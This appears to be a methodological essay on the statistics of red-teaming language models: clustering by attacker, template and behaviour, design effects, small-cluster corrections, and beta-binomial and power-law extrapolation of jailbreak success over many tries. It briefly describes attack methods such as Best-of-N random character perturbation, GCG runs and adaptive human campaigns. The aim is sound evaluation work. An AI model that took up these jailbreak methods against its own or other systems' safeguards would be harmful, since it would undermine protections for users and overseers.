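Nobody has a complete register of harmful requests to draw from, so the formula for the wider population assumes a random draw that never took place. Benchmark makers can, however, sample at random from a pool that they define themselves. The public part of *General365* (2026), a test of reasoning, consists of 180 seed problems chosen at random from the full benchmark, together with their variants, 720 items in all. An analyst can use the public part to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark, but the sampling error must be based on 180 draws, not 720, because the variants were not drawn separately from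 their seeds. The full benchmark is still a list that people put together, so how well it represents reasoning in general remains a matter of judgement.

### How sampling and assignment decide the question

Economists face a similar question with clusters such as US states, and many adjust their standard errors whenever outcomes within a cluster are correlated. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision should depend instead on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned them to the conditions being compared. If a researcher draws people at random from a whole country to estimate an average, the ordinary standard error is correct even if people in the same state resemble each other, and adjusting it for states makes it too large.

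In the 2017 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by one unit in half the clusters and lowered it by one in the rest, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the population at random and assigned the treatment at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals contained the true value practically every time. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been the right one for the effect across all 1,000. They write that both standard errors are correct "but for different estimands". The sample looks the same in either case, so the analyst needs other information to tell whether the population contains clusters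 that the sample missed.

A later version by Abadie and colleagues covers the cases in between, where the sample contains a random share q of all clusters. They show that the correct variance is q times the variance for a complete set of clusters plus (1 − q) times the clustered variance. If testers choose 30 templates at random from a library of 40 to estimate the library's average ASR, variation between templates adds only a quarter as much to the variance as it would if the library were infinite.

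How testers are assigned to models is a separate reason to cluster. Suppose 20 testers make 50 attempts each, their success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and two models are equally vulnerable. If ten testers attack each model, the gap between the two ASRs has a standard error of about 9.3 points, because one model may happen to get the better testers. If every tester makes 25 attempts on each model, differences in skill cancel out and the standard error is about 2.6 points. The first design has the larger standard error even if only these 20 people are of interest, because chance still decides who attacks which model.

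### Testers, written lists and complete lists

A company that recruits 20 crowdworkers usually wants to know about people it did not recruit. The workers are then a sample of clusters, and the margin of error should include the variance between workers, divided by 20. The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, determines how many independent attempts their work is equivalent to. The margin covers only another round of recruitment through the same channel, which may attract few professional criminals. If the 20 are the company's permanent red team and the question is what that team can do, they are a fixed list.

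Twenty is also a small number of clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 for clustered standard errors. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

When the behaviours come from a hand-written list, the population of interest includes requests that nobody wrote down. The reasoning of Abadie and colleagues therefore implies that any claim about harmful requests in general needs the term for variation between behaviours. The formula still assumes a random draw, so it estimates how much the ASR would vary if the same people wrote another list in the same way. Including that estimate is better than treating the choice of behaviours as if it did not matter. But if the writers dropped every request that current models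 answer readily, the ASR will be too low for harmful requests in general, and the margin of error doesn't include that bias.

Many lists have quotas, such as ten behaviours for each of ten policy categories. A second list would have the same quotas, so the categories are fixed and only variation within them adds to the uncertainty from sampling behaviours. Treating the categories as fixed may reduce the estimated uncertainty only slightly. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between items within a category made up 72.2% of the variance of the overall score, and differences between categories only 7.7%.

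A public list can also become less representative because developers may train on it, deliberately or not. The ASR on the list then falls further than the ASR on similar requests. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that hides its test data from model developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

When a strategy list covers every known type, the strategies are fixed and add no sampling error to a claim about known types. Rambachan and Roth (2020) similarly write that when a researcher has data on all 50 US states, it may be unnatural to imagine an infinite population from which the states came. The average over known types still depends on how each type is weighted, and real attackers will not use every type equally often.

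The templates can be a sample even when the list of types is complete. If testers represent role play with one template, the type is fixed but the template is one of many they could have written, and the mango experiment suggests that wording can matter a great deal. To estimate how much templates of the same type differ, testers need at least two templates for some of the types.

### Attacks unlike those tested

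Treating attackers and strategies as random widens the interval to allow for other draws from the same population, but no variance formula allows for a different population. Suppose 20 known strategies have an average ASR of 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the analyst treats them as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average is only about 2.6% to 5.4%. If someone then invented a strategy that works 90% of the time, the interval would still be right about strategies like the original 20, but anyone who had used it as a forecast would be badly misled.

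If a developer expects a larger share of skilled attackers than the test had, an analyst can give more weight to the skilled ones in the log. But weighting can't account for a strategy that nobody tried. Testers can leave out one type of strategy at a time and check how well the others predict its ASR, which gives some idea of how surprising a new type's ASR might be. However, this check only covers types that people have already discovered.

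An analyst who is willing to guess how common new strategies will be can at least put bounds on the result. If a share w of future attempts will use untested strategies, and the tested ones keep their ASR of r, then

(1 − w) × r ≤ future ASR ≤ (1 − w) × r + w.

If r is 4% and w is 10%, the future ASR lies between 3.6% and 13.6%. Further tests of the known strategies would estimate the 4% more precisely but would not narrow the ten-point range. The guess of 10% is also unreliable, because once a new attack is known to work, other attackers will switch to it.

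## How many independent observations do clustered attempts amount to?

The amount of information lost to clustering depends on how many attempts each attacker makes and how alike that attacker's outcomes are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness as the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. It also equals the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. In the last section's example, the 20 testers had success rates that averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance between testers is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance of a single attempt by a randomly chosen tester is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the ICC is 0.04 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.19.

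### The design effect

Suppose G attackers make m attempts each, or N = Gm in all. Every attempt has variance σ², two attempts by the same attacker have a correlation equal to the ICC, and attempts by different attackers are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One attacker's attempts supply m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ICC × σ², so

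variance of one attacker's successes = mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The total over all attackers has G times this variance. The ASR is that total divided by N, which divides the variance by N²:

variance of the ASR = (σ² ÷ N) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The mean of N independent attempts would have a variance of σ² ÷ N, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. This factor is called the design effect, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) traces the term to survey research. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate.

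If the ICC is 0, the design effect is 1 and every attempt counts as one independent observation. If the ICC is 1, each attacker either always succeeds or always fails, so the design effect is m, the number of attempts per attacker, and the effective sample size is G, the number of attackers. Between these extremes, the effective sample size cannot exceed G ÷ ICC, however many attempts each attacker makes. The table shows the effective sample size for 20 attackers.

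| ICC | 50 attempts each (1,000 in all) | 500 attempts each (10,000 in all) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.02 | 505 | 911 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 196 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 66 | 67 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 20 testers made 50 attempts each. With an ICC of 0.19, the design effect is 10.3, so their 1,000 attempts have an effective sample size of 97.

A small ICC still matters when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller describe Moulton's analysis of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states, an average of 387 per state. The ICC was only 0.032, but for a variable that took the same value for everyone in a state, the design effect was 13.3 and the correct standard error was 3.7 times the ordinary one.

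### The clustered standard error

Testers seldom know the ICC in advance, and real attackers don't all make the same number of attempts. The cluster-robust standard error, which statisticians and economists developed in the 1980s, needs neither the ICC nor equal clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not Cameron's co-author Douglas Miller.) For an ASR, his formula is

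clustered SE = √[ naive SE² + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ÷ N² ].

Here sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and s̄ is the overall ASR. The naive SE is the usual one for a proportion, √[ s̄(1 − s̄) ÷ N ]. The sum Σ runs over every ordered pair of different attempts in the same cluster.

In the log of attackers A to D, s̄ is 0.32. A pair of successes adds 0.68² = 0.46 to the sum, a pair of failures adds 0.32² = 0.10, and a success paired with a failure subtracts 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.22. If outcomes within clusters are unrelated, these amounts roughly cancel and the naive SE remains. If all outcomes within each cluster are the same, there are no mixed pairs, so nothing is subtracted. Miller describes the formula as a sliding scale between these two cases.

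You can use a shortcut to calculate the clustered variance by hand. For each attacker, you take the actual number of successes, subtract the number expected at the overall ASR, and square the difference. You then add up the squares and divide the total by N².

| Attacker | Successes | Expected at 32% | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 116.64 |
| B | 2 | 6.4 | −4.4 | 19.36 |
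| C | 0 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 10.24 |
| D | 0 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 10.24 |
| Total | 32 | 32 | 0 | 156.48 |

Dividing 156.48 by 100² and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 0.125. The naive standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 100) = 0.047. The design effect, which is the clustered variance divided by the naive variance, is 7.2, so the 100 attempts give about as much precision as 14 independent ones.

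Part of that loss comes from attackers making different numbers of attempts. For unequal clusters, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 in the design effect with the average cluster size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. In the log this is 24 + 17 = 41, the same as if every attacker had made 42 attempts instead of the average of 25. A design effect of 7.2 therefore corresponds to an ICC of about 0.15. With the same ICC and 25 attempts by each attacker, the design effect would have been 4.6 and the effective sample size about 22.

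Miller compared the two standard errors on three ordinary benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. The last column below converts his ratios into effective sample sizes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
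| MGSM (each question in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but amounts to about a third as many independent observations. Of the three, MGSM is closest to a common red-team design in which testers insert each harmful request into ten templates.

### Why four attackers are too few

The estimate of 14 is very rough because the clustered variance is a sum of only four squares, and attacker A's square makes up three quarters of it. The sum is also probably too small, because A made most of the attempts and so pulled the overall ASR towards A's own rate. A has 10.8 more successes than expected at the overall ASR of 32%, but would have 27 more than expected at the other three attackers' combined rate of 5%.

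To estimate a standard error with a bootstrap, an analyst draws as many attackers as the log contains, with replacement, and takes all the attempts of each one drawn. If an attacker is drawn twice, that attacker's attempts count twice. The analyst computes the ASR of this new log, repeats this many times (Cameron and Miller consider 400 more than adequate for most purposes), and takes the standard deviation of the results. The analyst has to draw whole attackers because drawing single attempts would treat them as independent and reproduce the naive SE. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a Python library for comparing language models that includes a bootstrap of whole clusters.

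With four attackers there are only 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws, so simulation is unnecessary. The standard deviation of the ASR across these draws is 15.5 points, but the values fall into two separate groups. The ASR is never above 10% in the 81 draws that omit A, and never below 30% in the other 175. Cameron and Miller advise analysts to plot the bootstrap results because two separate humps are a sign that the answer depends on whether one particular cluster is included.

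In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2025) imagines 19 clusters of 500 observations and a twentieth with 10. The small cluster does little harm, and the sample behaves almost like one with 19 equal clusters. If the twentieth cluster instead has 10,000 observations, more than all the others together, he expects inference to be "dreadful". Attacker A, who made 60 of the 100 attempts, is a cluster of that kind.

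MacKinnon recommends checking the effective number of clusters, which falls as clusters become more unequal in size. He expects many methods to work fairly well when 50 clusters have an effective number of 48.7, but expects trouble when it is 11.7. For a plain ASR, the simplest version is N² divided by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. For the log, this gives 10,000 ÷ 4,200, or about 2.4.

### How many clusters are enough?

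Researchers have tested clustered standard errors on simulated data with no real effect, where a test at the 5% level should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. Cameron and Miller report two sets of these simulations, one by Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan on the effects of state policies and one by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller with a different design. The table gives the percentage of tests that wrongly found an effect.

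| Clusters | Bertrand and colleagues | Cameron, Gelbach and Miller | The same, with a jackknife correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3% | | |
| 30 | | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 6 | 11.5% | | |
| 5 | | 20.8% | 13.8% |

These figures are for clusters of equal size. With ten clusters of unequal size, five with 10 observations each and five with 50, the false positive rate was 18.3%. With ten equal clusters, it was 12.6% when each had 10 observations and 11.5% when each had 100. Unequal cluster sizes therefore raised the rate by much more than a tenfold increase in size lowered it.

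Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about 50 clusters from Cameron and Miller, who are less definite. They write that "few" may mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 clusters, depending on the situation, and that the threshold is higher when cluster sizes are unequal. MacKinnon says there is no simple rule. Many red teams have fewer than 20 people, and even a large crowd may have few effective clusters if a minority makes most of the attempts, as in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset.

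### The usual remedies

The simplest correction multiplies the clustered variance by G ÷ (G − 1). In the log, this factor is 4 ÷ 3, which raises the SE from 0.125 to 0.144. For a 95% interval, the analyst should also replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For four clusters, that multiplier is 3.18. The interval becomes 32% ± 46 points, or from below zero to 78%, compared with a naive interval of 23% to 41%. Cameron and Miller consider both adjustments a minimum, and found that even with them, tests usually still gave too many false positives.

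The cluster jackknife gives a better standard error (SE). It leaves out each attacker in turn and records how far the ASR moves. The variance is (G − 1) ÷ G times the sum of the squared movements. In the log, the ASR falls to 5% without A and rises to 37.5% without B, or to 35.6% without C or D. That gives an SE of 0.243, almost twice the clustered SE, and a 95% interval that includes every rate from 0% to 100%. That width is appropriate for a per-attempt rate that depends so heavily on one person. The average of the attackers' own rates, 15%, has a jackknife SE of only 0.119 because A counts for just a quarter of it, but it estimates a typical attacker's success rate, not the per-attempt rate.

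The wild cluster bootstrap is designed to test hypotheses when there are few clusters. To test whether the true ASR could be 10%, an analyst subtracts 10% from every outcome to get its deviation, then tosses a coin for each attacker to decide whether to reverse the sign of all that attacker's deviations. The analyst then recomputes the test statistic. Repeating the coin tosses many times shows how extreme the statistic tends to be when the hypothesis is true. The 95% interval consists of all the rates that this test doesn't reject.

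With very few clusters, there are not enough combinations of signs. G clusters give only 2^(G − 1) distinct sizes of the test statistic, or 16 with five clusters, so the method cannot distinguish between p-values below 1/16. With four clusters the limit is 1/8, and no result could be significant at the 5% level. Webb's version multiplies each cluster's deviations by one of six values instead of two, and MacKinnon recommends it for 12 clusters or fewer. This provides enough combinations, but the data still come from only a few attackers.

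MacKinnon compared these methods on an experiment with 627 economics students in 12 classes, four of which had received a treatment. He repeatedly added a made-up treatment to the real data and counted how often each method detected an effect. The rate was 18.7% with the ordinary clustered SE, 9.3% with the jackknife SE, and 6.1% with one form of the wild cluster bootstrap. Estimating a single ASR is easier, but comparing two models is a similar problem if four testers attack one model and eight others attack the other.

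### Small tests and the Bayesian alternative

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the multiplier of 1.96 itself. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution. They argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred data points are too small for this approximation, and they used simulations to measure how often various 95% intervals contain the true value.

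Each experiment used 100 randomly drawn true success rates. For each rate, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes), for a total of 80,000 datasets, and the whole process was repeated five times. With 100 independent outcomes, the CLT interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time rather than the intended 95%. The Wilson interval, an older method for proportions that never extends below 0% or above 100%, did well even at the smaller sizes.

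A further experiment used clustered outcomes. Each dataset had an overall success rate θ and a number d that set how similar its clusters' success rates were. Each cluster drew its success rate from a beta distribution with mean θ, and each outcome in the cluster succeeded with that probability. The ICC is then 1 ÷ (d + 1), which averages about 0.6 over the values of d used in the experiment. This is very strong clustering. In the smaller datasets, the naive CLT interval and Miller's clustered interval both contained the true θ less often than they should. Only a Bayesian interval that allowed for the clusters contained θ as often as it should at every sample size.

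To compute that interval, an analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from broad starting distributions and weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the successes seen in each cluster. The analyst then redraws from the pairs in proportion to their weights and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the redrawn θ values. Bowyer and colleagues do this in about a dozen lines of Python. The method is a small multilevel model because it gives every cluster its own success rate.

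The comparison favours the Bayesian interval in two ways. First, the simulated clusters' rates followed a beta distribution, as the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for θ, and coverage stayed close to 95%, but the clusters' rates still followed a beta distribution. Second, they compared the interval with the weakest form of the clustered SE, which uses a multiplier of 1.96 and no small-sample correction. They write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method tailored to such data, but economists had been using the wild cluster bootstrap since 2008. The results are a good reason to avoid the plain clustered interval in small tests, but they don't show that the Bayesian interval is better than the jackknife or the wild bootstrap.

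The Bayesian θ is also the average success rate across clusters, with each cluster counted equally. For the log, it therefore estimates the same quantity as the 15%, so an analyst should not report its interval with the 32%.

### Attackers and behaviours at once

These methods all assume that different clusters are unrelated. When clusters are nested, such as sessions within attackers, the usual solution is to use the larger ones. Cameron and Miller suggest moving to broader clusters until the standard error stops changing much. If several entrants share a working prompt, it is safer to treat them as one cluster.

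That doesn't work when attackers and behaviours are crossed. Two attempts by A on different behaviours are related through A, and attempts by A and B on the same behaviour are related through its difficulty. Two-way clustering counts every pair of attempts that shares an attacker, a behaviour or both. The analyst computes the clustered variance three times and combines the results:

two-way variance = variance clustered by attacker + variance clustered by behaviour − variance clustered by attacker–behaviour pair.

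We subtract the third variance because the other two both include pairs of attempts by A on the same behaviour. If the three standard errors are 6, 5 and 3 points, the two-way standard error is √(36 + 25 − 9), or 7.2 points. Cameron and Miller warn against clustering only by attacker–behaviour pair, which treats A's attempts on different behaviours as unrelated. In this example, it would give a standard error of 3 points.

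The second grouping matters much more in some datasets than in others. Cameron and Miller report that, in data on trade between 98 countries, clustering by both countries in each pair made standard errors 36% larger than clustering by one. In a study of wages and injury risk, clustering by occupation as well as industry made only a modest difference.

Two-way clustering needs many clusters of both kinds, so its reliability is limited by whichever kind has fewer. In the prompt injection competition, that would be the behaviours, since there were only a few dozen of them and hundreds of entrants. The subtraction can also produce a variance that is far too small or negative, especially with few clusters. MacKinnon advises computing both one-way standard errors and the two-way one, and using the largest.

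### When shared difficulty cancels

In a comparison of two models, clustering can make the naive SE too large instead of too small. Cameron and Miller give a more general design effect for comparisons:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC × r,

where r is the correlation, within a cluster, of the thing being compared. If every tester attacks only one model, all of a tester's attempts have the same target and r is 1. If each tester splits m attempts evenly between the two models, r is slightly negative, at −1 ÷ (m − 1), and the design effect becomes 1 − ICC.

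This explains the result for the 20 testers in the last section. With 500 attempts on each model, the naive SE of the difference in ASR is 2.9 points. A design effect of 10.3 raises it to 9.3 points when each tester attacks only one model, and a design effect of 0.81 lowers it to 2.6 points when each tester attacks both.

The same thing happens when two models face the same prompts. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance of the gap by 2 ÷ N times the covariance between the models' chances on each prompt. That covariance was negative for models X and Y, so pairing widened their interval.

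Prompts can still form clusters after pairing. If one template works much better on one model than on the other, the gap will be similar for every request sent through it. Miller handles this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and applying the clustered formula to the differences, with each template as a cluster.

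## Does another try at the same behaviour count as new evidence?

Two-way clustering treats all attempts at one behaviour as related, but it does not account for how one attempt leads to the next. A tester may resample by sending the same prompt again, or may send a new variant each time without looking at earlier results. An adaptive attacker reads each response and uses it to improve the next prompt.

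With resampling and independent variants, every try has the same chance of success, which testers have to estimate from the outcomes.

### Success over K tries

Suppose each try at a behaviour succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

The Top-1 of K rate is the average of this quantity over behaviours. It depends on both the average p and how p varies across behaviours, as in the temperature experiment of Chouldechova and colleagues. The average p is 10% in all three rows below.

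| Spread of p over behaviours | ICC | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every behaviour has p = 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| p follows Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |
| A tenth always break, the rest never do | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), describes a quantity between 0 and 1 whose mean is α ÷ (α + β). Beta(0.1, 0.9) is very uneven: about 62% of behaviours have a p below 1%, and a few have a p close to 100%. The average chance that K tries all fail is a product of K factors,

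β ÷ (α + β) × (β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1) × … × (β + K − 1) ÷ (α + β + K − 1).

For ten tries this is 0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × … × 9.9/10 = 0.74, which leaves 26% for at least one success.

Each factor is the chance that the next try fails if all the earlier ones failed. In this example, the first try at a behaviour has a 10% chance of succeeding, the second has a 5% chance if the first failed, and the tenth has a 1% chance if the first nine failed. If the first try succeeds, the second has a 55% chance of succeeding.

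The ICC determines how much the extra tries add to an estimate of the one-shot rate. Ten tries at each behaviour have a design effect of 1, 5.5 or 10 in the three rows, which makes them equivalent to 10, 1.8 or 1 independent attempts per behaviour. For the Top-1 of 10 rate, ten tries count as only one observation in every row, because together they produce a single result for the behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successful, and its errors are independent, then 63% of behaviours that never really break will appear broken after 100 tries. The inflation is smaller if the judge's errors are concentrated on a few behaviours.

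### New variants and new responses

Hughes and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple attack based on independent variants, Best-of-N jailbreaking. For text, it makes random changes to letters and capitalisation and tries again until something works. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the number of variants, N, from the number of responses to each variant, M. For one behaviour,

chance of at least one success = 1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N,

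where p is now the success probability of a particular variant.

Suppose half of all variants succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. Ten new variants with one response each produce at least one success 65% of the time. Ten responses to a single variant include a success 45% of the time, because half the time the tester has picked a variant that never succeeds. For the same total number of responses, using more variants never lowers the chance of at least one success, but Biroli finds that sampling several responses per variant can still use computing power more efficiently.

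### The beta-binomial model

Testers see only how many tries succeeded, never p itself. The beta-binomial model assumes that each behaviour's p comes from a beta distribution and that its tries are independent once p is set. The probability of k successes in n tries is then

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) ÷ B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n, and B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. An analyst multiplies these probabilities over all behaviours and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The behaviours don't need equal numbers of tries.

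The ICC of this model is 1 ÷ (α + β + 1). Bowyer and colleagues use the same formula in their simulations, with d in place of α + β. Together, the mean and the ICC determine α and β, and therefore the predicted success rate at every K.

That prediction depends on the beta shape as well as on the mean and the ICC. If 18% of behaviours break on 55% of tries and the rest never break, the mean is still 10% and the ICC is still 0.5. But the success rate after ten tries is 18% instead of the predicted 26%, and more tries won't raise it. You can calculate a design effect from an ICC, but not how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

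### Predicting many tries from a few

If testers have made at least K tries at each behaviour, they don't need a model. For a behaviour with s successes in n tries, they can calculate the share of all possible sets of K tries that contain a success:

1 − C(n − s, K) ÷ C(n, K).

With 2 successes in 20 tries, the subset method estimates a 76% chance of at least one success in K = 10 tries. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^K gives 65%, and estimates from this shortcut are too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of the subset method.

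When K is larger than n, extrapolation is necessary. The shortcut does this badly because it gives a behaviour with no successes in 100 tries a zero chance of ever breaking. A behaviour with a p of 0.1% has a 90% chance of showing no successes in 100 tries, but a 63% chance of showing at least one in 1,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta-binomial model for this. They fit α and β to n tries per behaviour, then carry the observed failure rate forward:

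predicted ASR at N tries = 1 − (1 − ASR at n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α.

In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, the failure rate after 10 tries is 74%. Multiplying by (10 ÷ 1,000)^0.1 = 0.63 gives a predicted failure rate of 47% after 1,000 tries, which agrees with the table. A larger α makes failures disappear faster. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, but their formula is clear.)

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The largest error was 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, where they predicted 82.5% and the true ASR was 88.6%. For one combination, they used only ten tries per request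 to predict an ASR of 93.05% at 50 tries, and the true figure was 93.3%.

They also used 200 tries per request to predict how many tries an attacker needs to reach a 95% attack success rate. In the three cases they report, the predictions were off by 4% to 19%.

These are good results, but the predictions and the true values are for the same 159 requests, so the reported errors include almost no variation from the choice of requests. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for this formula also allows only for error in α and treats the ASR at n tries as exact. If the requests are a sample and that ASR is 60%, it has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

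Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give intervals that include this uncertainty. They fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions to results on reasoning benchmarks, not attacks. With 30 tasks and five tries at each, their 95% intervals for performance over 60 tries were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the subset method when there are at least K tries and the mixture model when there are fewer.

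### Why the hardest behaviours matter most

If each try at a behaviour has a fixed probability p of success, the chance that all K tries fail shrinks exponentially with K. The average of that chance over behaviours often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of K. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower decline to how p is distributed near zero across behaviours. Attacks on easy behaviours succeed early, so the failures that remain at large K come mostly from behaviours with a tiny p.

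They prove that the average failure rate falls in proportion to K^(−b) at large K if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. For a beta distribution, b equals α. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1 ÷ (K + 1). In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, b is 0.1, so ten times as many tries removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures.

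Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the data from Best-of-N jailbreaking, which cover 159 HarmBench requests. The failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of tries, while the average across requests followed a power law for most of the target models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack had broken that model on every request within the available tries, so no group of very hard requests slowed the fall in the average. They suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark makers choose items with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking patterns.

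People often extrapolate by plotting the success rate against K on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the points on this plot are not independent, because they all come from the same tries, and that some are much more precise than others. The slope may also differ between small and large K. Their beta-binomial predictions came closer to results based on 10,000 tries per problem.

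Biroli disputes the power law. In his model, the logarithm of a behaviour's success probability follows roughly a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard behaviours than a beta distribution does. The exponent then grows slowly with the number of tries instead of staying constant. He fitted this model to results from at most 100 variants per request and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000 variants. If he is right, a beta-binomial prediction will be too low once the number of tries is large enough.

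His evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of his experiments, he added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. An outside attacker usually can't do this, but he found the same structure when he changed letters instead. A failure count alone can't settle the question, because after 100 tries a p of 0.01% looks almost the same as a p of zero. Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000 has held up in a fair test, but extrapolating to a million would depend mostly on the assumed shape.

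### Is an adaptive campaign one trial?

These formulas don't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks because their model requires each attempt to be an independent draw with the same success probability p. For adaptive attacks, the natural unit is the campaign, which is one run of the attack from a fresh start.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last, "has run one trial, not a hundred". The probes are neither independent nor identically distributed. Replicating the trial requires rerunning the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Kaur is mainly concerned with tests that find no harm, but the argument applies to any attack success rate.

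Suppose a team runs 20 campaigns of up to 50 attempts each, and eight succeed. If the campaigns are independent, the estimated success rate per campaign is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20), or 11 percentage points. The sample size is the 20 campaigns, even though the team may have made almost a thousand attempts. By the same reasoning, the 500 steps of a GCG run count as one trial.

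When the attacker is a program, a tester can easily avoid shared state between campaigns by restarting it with a new seed and deleting its saved prompts. This is nearly impossible with a human attacker, who remembers what worked, so a person's second campaign against the same behaviour is partly a continuation of the first.

Campaigns against the same behaviour share its difficulty, so even a completely fresh start doesn't make them independent evidence about behaviours in general. The formulas for K tries apply again, with each campaign counted as one try. If each campaign has a 40% chance of breaking any behaviour, three fresh campaigns per behaviour will break about 78% of behaviours. But if 40% of behaviours always break and the rest never do, three campaigns will still break only 40%. Kaur's rule prevents the worst overcounting, but the analyst must still cluster the campaigns by behaviour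 and by operator.

### What the attempts inside a campaign add

The rule would be too strict if it made testers discard everything but each campaign's final result. A model is more exposed if a campaign succeeds on attempt 2 than if it succeeds on attempt 90. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study the time until death or relapse, can take the number of attempts into account.

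Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the hazards, where hₜ is the chance that attempt t succeeds if all earlier attempts in the campaign failed. The probability that the first success comes on attempt T is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_(T−1)) × h_T.

This equation doesn't require the attempts to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier failures. Every attempt therefore contributes one factor to the probability of the data. A hundred failed probes in one campaign give one observation of each of a hundred hazards. They count as a hundred observations of a single rate only if the hazard stays constant, and an attacker who learns from earlier attempts is trying to change it.

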